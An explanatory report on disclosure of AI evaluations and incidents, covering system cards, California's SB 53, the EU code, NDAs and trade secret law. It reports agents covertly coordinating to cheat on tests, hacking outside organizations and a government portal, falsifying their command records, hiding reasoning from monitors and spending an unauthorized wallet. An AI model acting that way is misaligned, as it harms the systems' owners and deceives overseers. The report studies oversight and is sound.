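# Who may disclose AI model outputs and internal evaluations to the public

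## What there is to disclose, who holds it, and what "may" means

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train large AI models, run them for customers and use them in their own work. These developers learn things about their models that outsiders cannot see, such as how often a model cheats on a test and what it wrote while cheating. They publish some of this information. The rest can still reach the public through an employee, an outside organization that tests the model under contract, an independent researcher or an ordinary user, each bound by different contracts, laws and professional customs.

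Much of what a developer knows about a model comes from evaluations, which are tests of its abilities, behavior or safeguards. A tester gives the model a batch of tasks and records what it does. A program, a person or another model then scores the record by some rule. Some models are agents, meaning that they act through tools such as a command line or a web browser instead of only answering questions. Tests of agents normally run in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from the outside world. An internal evaluation is one whose results the developer holds.

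The public mostly sees these results in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. System cards grew out of model cards, a format dating from 2018. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalizing the broader format, on the grounds that risk arises along the whole chain from data to finished product, not only in the model. The contents vary a good deal. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compared the documents for several models of that year and found the most extensive safety testing in the one for OpenAI's GPT-5, and the most detailed reporting on agents and on cheating in the one for Anthropic's Claude 4.5. In a sample of 100 model cards, technical categories appeared more than 90% of the time, while safety-critical ones often appeared less than half the time. Results are also scattered across leaderboards, papers and company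 blogs, so readers often cannot tell what a given report omits. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) makes this problem central to its case for a common format.

### The kinds of information

One episode includes examples of most of what a developer might disclose. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. Many of the tasks were impossible. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to leave one another messages in a shared software repository. About 1,200 of them used this method, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for clues about how to fool the test's scoring. OpenAI then let in three outside investigators, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety research organization. They published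 their account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

The least secret information is what a model returns to its user. Both the user and the developer have a copy, and publishing it lets anyone check a claim about how the model behaves. Publication can usually do little harm, because another user could get much the same answer, but an output may contain dangerous instructions or somebody's private data. Agents also leave outputs in public places. In September 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a dormant German software wiki and rebuilt the deleted pages from its edit history. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode.

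Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers keep this text, called the chain of thought, and often show users only a summary, partly because a rival could train its own model on the original. The raw text is valuable to safety testers because it can show whether a model that fails a dangerous task is unable to do it or is declining to. In the Hugging Face case, one agent wrote "We've found other agents!" when it found the message board. But reasoning text is not always reliable. According to insiders cited in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or produce a cover story for whoever is monitoring it.

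Publishing an evaluation score rarely teaches anybody how to do harm, but the risk is that readers will misinterpret it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of certain test runs. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, relayed the company's qualification that these were adversarial tests in which the model could not finish the task without escaping. A reader who sees the number without that condition will probably think the model is worse than it is. A score can just as easily make a model look better than it is, if the developer tests it only with all safeguards switched on.

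A transcript records what a model was told, what it wrote and what actions it took. The developer holds the transcripts of its own tests, which outsiders need to check a score. Transcripts are also bulky and sometimes hazardous. OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators about 1,300, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that transcripts can contain details about specific pathogens or weaknesses in a model's safeguards. They suggest redacting sensitive passages that are not core to the result.

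Incident logs record episodes in which a model did something it should not have, in a test or in the real world. The developer has the records, so it is usually the first to find an incident and be able to disclose it. Anthropic discovered that its models had compromised three outside organizations only after reviewing more than 141,000 evaluation runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. OpenAI rated two of its own incidents "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Publication lets the injured party make repairs and other developers look for the same fault, but publishing too early can point attackers to an unfixed vulnerability. Raw counts can also overstate the harm. Mills describes OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers as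 investigating tens of thousands of episodes, but these include failed attempts and tests designed to provoke misbehavior, and most are not known to have hurt anyone.

The materials behind a test are its prompts, task files and scoring rule. Whoever built the test holds them, whether that is the developer, a university group or an outside evaluator. Other people need these materials to repeat the test. But a collection of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards is useful to an attacker, and publishing a test can change the behavior it is meant to measure. The ExploitGym agents, for example, read the paper describing their own test. They wrongly inferred that a scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, and at least a fifth of the agents Wijk and colleagues studied showed clear interest in tampering with the record.

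Developers most closely guard a model's architecture (its internal design) and its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Some companies publish their weights. For the others, a leak would be permanent, and anyone with the file could remove the safeguards. Testers with access to the internals can find abilities that question-and-answer testing misses. But even with partial access, a skilled tester can work out facts about a model's size and design from the probabilities it assigns to its next word. OpenAI made few cuts to the investigators' report, but it did remove details of how it trained and used the main model in the Hugging Face attack, citing intellectual property.

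A finding and its proof are often different kinds of material. The statement "The model tampered with its logs" is harmless to publish, but the transcript that proves it may show exactly how the tampering works. Many disputes over disclosure are about how much of the proof must be disclosed with the finding.

### Who might receive it

Disclosure is not all or nothing. The possible recipients, from the narrowest to the broadest, are roughly these:

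1. The developer's own staff and board. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists AI safety concerns among the things workers may report internally. Under a procedure the company announced in September 2026, any employee may flag a suspected case of model misbehavior for review, and staff who think a case should be public but lose the argument can take it to senior leadership, as Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report.
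2. A regulator. California, for instance, requires developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally.
3. A vetted outside group, such as the METR and Redwood investigators, who worked on OpenAI's premises for six days and saw raw transcripts that the public has not seen.
4. The press. More than two dozen people spoke to Mills about fears inside Anthropic and OpenAI. A reporter can check a document and print only part of it, but the source no longer controls which part.
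5. Everyone, through a system card, a blog post or a leak.

Two proposals from 2026 would limit sensitive material to the smaller audiences on this list. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that auditors give full reports to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and publish a summary or a redacted version. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, would likewise keep public statements at a high level and send the details to regulators or trusted third parties. This lowers the risk of a leak, but the public has to trust the judgment of the few who read the full version, so their independence matters a good deal.

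### Three meanings of "may"

The question whether someone may disclose a finding runs together three others.

A disclosure is permitted if no contract or law forbids it. The usual obstacles are confidentiality agreements, which employees and contracted testers sign, and trade secret law, which covers information that is valuable because its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

A disclosure is protected if the law forbids an employer from punishing the person who made it. Protection normally depends on what the person reported and to whom. A company can also make its own promises, but these are different from a statute that binds it. OpenAI (2026), for example, describes its policy as protecting employees' rights to make protected disclosures.

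A disclosure is justified on balance if the good it can be expected to do outweighs the harm, given the other ways to address the matter. That depends on who receives the information and what they can do with it. No contract or statute settles the question, and informed people will disagree.

An invented case shows how the answers can differ. A tester employed by a developer is evaluating an unreleased model on programming tasks. The model fails one, deletes the log entry that records the failure and writes a new entry recording success. The tester tells a manager, who replies that the release will go ahead on schedule. The tester has signed a confidentiality agreement. Local law protects employees who report a serious danger to a regulator, and this counts as one, but the law does not cover reports to the press.

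If the tester sends the transcript to the regulator, that breaks the wording of the agreement, but the employer may not retaliate. This disclosure is also easy to justify, because the regulator can act on the transcript without spreading it. If the tester instead tells a reporter only that the model falsifies its logs, the agreement forbids it and the law does not protect the tester. Telling the reporter might still be justified, for example if the regulator has done nothing for months and hospitals are about to rely on those logs. Posting the whole transcript online is harder to justify if it teaches readers to doctor the logs of software already in use. The developer owns the transcript and could lawfully post all of it, including the doctoring method, but that would be a bad idea.

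Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence in at least 96 of their transcripts, about 7%, that agents had falsified the record of their own commands. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST". All the falsifications they found were small trials, though they could not rule out subtler ones. Even a genuine leaked transcript may therefore contain a false record. Wijk and colleagues could publish their findings because OpenAI had agreed to a report, while keeping the right to redact non-public information.

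### Why outsiders depend on the developer

Outsiders learn only what the developer lets them learn, apart from what users see and what agents leave on the open web. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers who give assessors non-public information usually do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that the developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Access is often limited. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as adequate for most outside evaluations, while outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. The Hugging Face investigators had many transcripts but could not question the main model involved. Developers have good reasons for caution, because outside access takes staff time and can leak secrets. Brundage and colleagues want far more scrutiny,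 but they accept that many of the details are legitimately confidential. Companies also often submit to assessments that no law requires, though they can narrow or withdraw the access they grant voluntarily.

The dependence is greatest for models that are never released to the public. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organization that developed it. Mills reports that by November 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and staff were debating whether to keep future models in-house permanently. An Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged to Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that staff may work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the public product's safety filters. *Internal Deployment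 Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that an internal research system, unlike a public chatbot, might be able to run code on company servers and modify production systems. A misaligned model with that access could skew safety research or poison its successors' training data, and the public would never see an output that revealed it.

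## What developers must publish and what they choose to publish

A developer can usually publish its own test results without asking permission. OpenAI chooses to post incident reports on its website, for example, while California requires large developers to post their safety policies. Governments also use confidential reports and subpoenas to collect information that they keep from the public. A law can therefore require a developer to give the government a lot of information while the public learns little more than the developer chooses to publish.

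### What the law requires

The most detailed American rules are in California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, in force since January 2026. It applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

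The law is mainly about catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's control. Serious harm to one user, such as from a chatbot that encourages their delusions, could fall outside this definition.

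A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it handles these risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally. The developer must review it every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A developer that breaks its own framework violates the law.

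The second public document is a transparency report, which a developer must publish before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A system card can serve as this report. The basic requirements are limited to details such as a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law does not require them to publish transcripts, prompts or individual test scores.

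Developers must publish this report only when they release a model to third parties. Late amendments to the bill removed risk assessments of internal models from the public disclosure requirements, according to a California Legislature analysis. Large developers instead send confidential summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

Developers may redact the documents they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. A company might state in a system card that it cut two pages of laboratory detail from a pathogen test to protect public safety. Readers would know that the pages exist but could not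 tell whether the company cut too much, and the law assigns no outsider to check before publication.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. Only the state attorney general can sue a large developer for breaking these rules. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million.

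Developers report incidents to the state rather than the public. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of critical incident involve actual harm: death or injury from unauthorized access to model weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

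These reports are exempt from California's public records law because, according to the legislature, they may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The state may share them with other parts of government. From January 2027, it must also produce an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information, which may show that several incidents occurred without identifying the companies involved.

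Under the European Union's rules, too, most of the detail goes to officials. Kodama and Chen of METR set out these rules in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), a guide for laboratory staff. The AI Act applies to companies that have trained a model available in the EU using at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. A code of practice explains how they can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it. Meta declined, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements. The EU has expected signatories to follow the code since August 2025, and enforcement is due to begin in August 2026.

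The code's incident deadlines depend on the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of the resolution. These reports go to the AI Office and national authorities, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out. The code asks signatories to publish only summaries of their safety framework and model reports, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk.

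New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as similar to California's SB 53, except that it requires more detailed frameworks and allows 72 hours instead of 15 days for incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 requires an annual outside audit, while SB 53 requires developers only to describe how they use outside assessors and how far those assessors took part.

### OpenAI's agents and the limits of voluntary disclosure

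Few of the episodes that embarrassed OpenAI in 2026 clearly fell under an American reporting duty, so they help show what a developer discloses when it is largely free to choose. The main dates are below.

| Episode | When it happened | When OpenAI found out | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki | May 24 to June 22 | Apparently by June 21 | Researchers published on September 4; OpenAI acknowledged it on September 5 |
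| Medicare portal, Australia | June 18 | By September; exact date unclear | Government told in September; prime minister announced it on September 23 |
| Unauthorized cryptocurrency payment | June 26 | September | OpenAI published it in mid-October |
| Hugging Face attack | July | About a week later | OpenAI disclosed it in July and published a technical report in August |
| Activity affecting over 100 organizations | Various dates | During a review after the Hugging Face attack | Notices sent by September 26; total announced around October 1 |
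| All 19 cases on OpenAI's disclosure page | January to October 6, mostly May and June | Often months later | Published by October 16 |

The wiki case is the most damaging to OpenAI, because the company seems to have known about it and kept quiet. According to a timeline by Simon Willison, a software developer who put the researchers' data into a searchable database, agents began posting on the wiki on May 24. A moderator cleaned up the wiki on June 2, but the agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from June 16. They were sharing ways to cheat on the tests that OpenAI was giving them. When moderators deleted their pages, one agent directed the others to a backup page. Visitors from OpenAI network addresses came to the site on June 21, according to SiliconANGLE, and the editing stopped the next day. The researchers inferred that OpenAI staff had noticed and shut the agents down.

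If that is right, OpenAI waited about two and a half months to acknowledge the episode, and did so only after outsiders had exposed it. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that unnamed employees had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, which is narrower than the allegation. In a later article, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) writes that the company reportedly knew for months.

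OpenAI said it had not disclosed the episode because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared" already, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, and because the industry had no standard for disclosing misbehavior of this kind. The second reason is fair, but the first is weaker because the closest parallel, the Hugging Face attack, took place only in July. A public account in June would have warned other developers, and perhaps more of OpenAI's own staff, that agents under test could find one another on the internet and coordinate their cheating. A few weeks later, another group of agents did the same and attacked a company.

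Probably no law required OpenAI to tell the public. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events. The obvious obstacle under SB 53 is that nobody died or was injured. A prosecutor might argue that agents that hid their cheating from monitors were deceiving their developer, but would also have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk. In Europe, The Next Web judged that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts did not fit neatly into any of the code's categories. The European Commission nevertheless confirmed on September 7 that it had received a report on the episode from OpenAI. It would not say when, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI informed European officials promptly in June or only once the story was out.

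After the Hugging Face attack, US Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of any similar cases. According to Ryan, the company refused to answer.

The Medicare case raises a different problem because the victim could have acted on the information. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) recounts how an OpenAI agent, while researching public spending on medicines during an internal exercise, broke into a portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. The portal held private information, though the agent did not reach individuals' medical records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that officials heard of the breach almost three months later. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company admitted it should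 have notified the government promptly after discovering the breaches. It is hard to think of a good reason for the delay, since privately warning a system's owner does not spread a dangerous technique or give away a trade secret.

By September 26, OpenAI had warned more than 100 organizations of "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). The warnings came from a broad review that the company began after the Hugging Face attack, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). But outsiders were still finding cases that OpenAI had not made public. Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, describes research that found attacks on Australian government sites, an American data site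 and the University of New Mexico. The research also suggested that OpenAI's agents may have attacked a cryptocurrency exchange as late as September.

The company also changed its policy, and on September 16 it published the first six cases under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The framework covers unauthorized actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. The framework is much broader than SB 53's list of critical incidents because a case can qualify without any deaths or any link to catastrophe, as the wiki episode would have.

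The published cases also give more detail than a statutory summary would have to. In one that OpenAI rated critical, a model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Its reasoning text contains repeated doubts about whether this was ethical, but the model went ahead. The automated grader that scored its work did not consistently flag the behavior. In the cryptocurrency case, a model found a wallet that its testers had not given it, reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned" and spent some of it to finish a task. These details help other developers, who may be using similar graders. However, OpenAI did not name the government website, so the site's users cannot tell whether the case concerns them.

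The dates suggest that slow detection was as much of a problem as secrecy. In mid-October, OpenAI added four cases from June, three of which it had not known about until August or September, Forlini reports. It learned of the Hugging Face attack a week late because its monitoring had not alerted the researchers running the test, according to Fortune (2026). A legal deadline that starts on the day of discovery would not have revealed any of these cases sooner. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring for misalignment to all of its evaluations and much of its training. In its most recent case, from October 6, an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. OpenAI had published that case by October 16, so the wider monitoring may be helping.

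### What Anthropic disclosed to its own disadvantage

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 14, 2026 is better evidence for trusting developers, because in it the company revealed a serious failure that outsiders had little chance of finding. These details come from The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, so nobody was alerted. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and had vetted many of them poorly. Anthropic wrote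 that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

To find out whether anyone had taken advantage of this, Anthropic used a model, Claude Sonnet 5, to read every message that humans had sent in that period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, but added that finding it made other unknown gaps more likely.

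The company also corrected its previous report. In February it had rated the risk from its models as very low without considering the contractor platforms. It has now raised that February rating to low. It also raised its current estimate for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. In a separate lapse, contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. The models included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable, which was exposed for about two weeks without the biological classifiers that block answers.

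Few companies publish this kind of information about themselves, and Anthropic says it did so partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gaps. But the public learned of the contractor problem only about four months after Anthropic fixed it, and the company redacted one incident in full. Anthropic had given an instance of its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft report misrepresented or left out anything important. The model wrote that the draft was largely faithful, but that the redacted incident was among the most informative about alignment and that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version. It also described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but did not revise the report to address them.

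A review by the developer's own model is an unusual check, and 24 minutes is a short time for it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, has the power to demand an outside audit of these reports but had not used it. The February report is a good argument for an audit, because Anthropic had not looked at the contractor platforms and readers had no way of knowing that. The company does not appear to have hidden anything in the report.

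### Measuring transparency

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria, taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They supported each score with quotations and an explanation of their reasoning. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process.

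The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that combined the best practices already in use among the 12 would score 54%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. Some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification.

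Stelling and colleagues scored documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. They measured whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and another team might have scored some criteria differently. They also acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a young field when the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. The gap between 18% and 54% is harder to dismiss, because it compares the companies only with one another.

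These results matter more now that California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. The law makes companies cover a fixed list of topics, but it also gives them a reason to write vaguely, because a company that says it "may consider" pausing development can hardly be in violation, unlike one that promises to pause at a defined threshold. Stelling and colleagues observe that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The documents they scored have since changed. OpenAI (2026) published a new Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices line up with SB 53 and the EU code.

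Incident counts are a poor substitute for such scores. The catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* takes 21 of its cases from Anthropic's system cards, 13 of them about Mythos Preview alone, and three from an OpenAI blog post. Two more came from companies that shared them anonymously. The catalogue leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehavior. Anthropic's count is seven times OpenAI's, more likely because Anthropic had written more down than because its models misbehave seven times as often. The compilers warn that they cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

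### Should developers decide?

The best argument for leaving disclosure to developers is that they know what is sensitive. A company's engineers can tell whether a transcript shows an unfixed security hole, or whether a harmless-looking passage reveals how a safeguard works. A legislator writing a general rule cannot make those judgments, and an official who receives thousands of pages may not have time to. California accepted part of this argument when it let developers make their own redactions.

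Developers also know what would embarrass them, and outsiders can rarely tell whether they cut something for that reason. OpenAI said nothing about the wiki for two and a half months, and it is not clear that this protected anybody. The duty to explain redactions helps a little, but it applies only to documents that the law already requires a company to publish, so it doesn't help with an incident that the company never mentions.

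Another argument is that mandatory disclosure may discourage testing. If a company has to publish every bad result, it can avoid bad publicity by running fewer or easier tests. Deadlines that start at discovery make this worse, because a company that does not look for incidents has none to report. This is a good reason not to require developers to publish everything. SB 53 partly addresses this risk by excluding deception that a test was designed to provoke, so a laboratory can try hard to make a model misbehave without creating a reportable incident.

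But voluntary disclosure has the same problem, arguably in a worse form. When Anthropic published its August report, most of the press coverage led with the higher risk rating. A rival that had never looked at its own contractor platforms got no such coverage. If every large developer had to report on the same questions, the honest ones would stand out less. Governments can also require the testing itself. The EU code calls for signatories to evaluate their models and, in most cases, to bring in independent evaluators, so a company that skips testing would not be complying.

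Developers can also change a voluntary policy faster than a legislature can amend a law. OpenAI's framework addressed coordination between agents within weeks of the wiki story, while the statutes still do not clearly cover it. But a company can drop a voluntary policy just as quickly, and OpenAI announced this one only after independent researchers had caught the company out. A sensible division would require developers to promptly notify anyone whose systems a model has broken into and to give regulators the full details of serious incidents, but let developers decide how much of the remaining technical material to publish. Regulators would also need to publish when they received each report, which the European Commission declined to do in the wiki case.

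Governments can also demand information about a particular case after the fact. Around the start of October 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving its models, Nolan reports. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported in October that the commission had confirmed sending subpoenas to both. Fifteen states had already demanded that evidence about the Hugging Face attack be kept, according to The Next Web.

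Investigators can subpoena internal messages and drafts that no publication rule covers, and the company does not get to choose what is relevant. Only the investigators receive this material, and they may keep it confidential for years. The public may see some of it if a case goes to court, but a settlement could leave most of it sealed.

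## Confidentiality agreements and non-disparagement clauses

An employee who runs a test is normally much less free to discuss it than the developer is, because the employee has signed a contract. Press coverage often confuses two kinds of contractual restriction. A confidentiality agreement, or non-disclosure agreement (NDA), prohibits revealing specified information, even if it flatters the company. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticizing the company, even with public facts or opinion.

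The table lists four things that someone who signed both a confidentiality agreement and a non-disparagement clause might say in public after leaving a developer. It shows how typical versions of each term would apply.

| Statement | Confidentiality agreement | Non-disparagement clause |
|---|---|---|
| "The unreleased model solved 40% of the hacking tasks." | Forbids it, because the score is secret | Allows it, unless it makes the company look bad |
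| "The system card reports that the model tried to escape its sandbox. Releasing it was reckless." | Allows it, because the result is public | Forbids it |
| "Management doesn't take safety seriously." | Allows it, if no secret facts come with it | Forbids it |
| "I signed a promise not to criticize the company." | Allows it, unless the agreement makes its own terms confidential | Probably allows it, as a neutral fact |

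Close cases depend on the contract's wording. Some non-disparagement clauses cover only false or malicious statements, but many have no exception for true ones. Someone who signs a clause without that exception may be liable for criticism that is true, even though truth is a defense to a defamation suit.

### What counts as confidential

A typical confidentiality agreement covers any non-public information that the employee learns at work. It usually makes exceptions for information that is already public through no fault of the employee, that the employee knew before joining, or that a court orders the employee to reveal. Internal test scores, transcripts and incident logs would nearly always be covered. The company can fire an employee who reveals them, sue for damages, or ask a court to block publication.

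Trade secret law covers less information than confidentiality agreements but gives the company stronger remedies. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because people who could profit from disclosing or using it do not know it and cannot easily discover it. State laws and the European Union's Trade Secrets Directive use similar tests. A US court can order someone who willfully and maliciously reveals a trade secret to pay up to three times the company's loss, plus its legal fees.

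A developer that restricts access to its test results will easily meet the secrecy condition. Whether an unfavorable safety result also has the right kind of economic value depends on why it is valuable. Suppose a developer spends six months on a new training method and finds that it makes models lie more often. The finding is valuable to a rival, which could use it to avoid the same mistake. American trade secret law has long recognized such "negative" information, including research proving that a process does not work.

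Now suppose the result is only that a finished model lies to its users 5% of the time, and the developer wants to keep this secret because customers might leave. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about safety data on pesticides, the US Supreme Court distinguished this kind of harm from the loss of a trade secret. If publishing data reveals a product's harmful side effects and sales fall, the Court reasoned, the company loses money because buyers value the product less, not because rivals have gained from its research. That passage was a footnote in a case about government takings of property, so it does not settle how a court would treat an AI evaluation. A developer could also reply that rivals would use the 5% figure to win customers, and that the 2016 Act mentions value from "disclosure" as well as from "use". But the developer would find it harder to argue that this result is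 a trade secret than that the training method is.

The same document often contains both kinds of information. A transcript that shows a model lying may also reveal how the developer trained it, and a company can fairly object to publication of the training details. An employee is less likely to violate trade secret law by describing the behavior than by copying the file, but the confidentiality agreement still covers the finding itself.

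### Legal limits on enforcement

The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people from liability under federal and state trade secret law when they reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity also covers secrets disclosed in court documents filed under seal. Employers must give notice of the immunity in their confidentiality contracts with employees and contractors. An employer cannot collect exemplary damages or legal fees under the Act from a person who did not get this notice.

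This immunity is useful to a worried employee, but it has large gaps. It does not cover disclosures to reporters, nonprofits or the public. It also applies only to suspected violations of law, and a model can be alarming even if nobody has broken the law. California's SB 53 has narrowed this gap, because an employee who sees a large developer skip a test promised in its published safety framework can now report a suspected violation. The immunity refers only to trade secret law, so a company might still try to sue for breach of contract.

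The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, adopted Rule 21F-17 in 2011. The rule forbids anyone from impeding a person who wants to tell SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC first used it against a contract in 2015, when the engineering company KBR paid a $130,000 penalty. KBR had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a form warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without its lawyers' approval. The SEC penalized KBR for the form's wording, although it knew of no employee whom the form had stopped from reporting and of no attempt by KBR to enforce it.

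The rule can apply to privately held companies, since they also sell shares to investors. But it only covers information relevant to securities law. An employee could use it to report that a developer told investors a model had passed a safety test it had failed. It would not cover a report that the test was too easy, unless the developer had misled investors about that.

European law is more generous to people who disclose wrongdoing directly to the public. The EU trade secrets directive requires courts to reject a claim against someone who revealed misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest, even if that person did not go to an official. English judges have developed their own public interest defense to breach of confidence claims. A leading case, *Lion Laboratories v Evans*, involved documents much like an internal evaluation. Two former employees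 had taken them from the maker of a breath-testing device that police used on drivers, and they cast doubt on the device's accuracy. In 1984 the Court of Appeal allowed the Daily Express to publish the documents because people might otherwise be wrongly convicted, and it did not require proof of misconduct by the company. The ruling was about what a newspaper could print, so an employee would be unwise to treat it as permission to take documents home.

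### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

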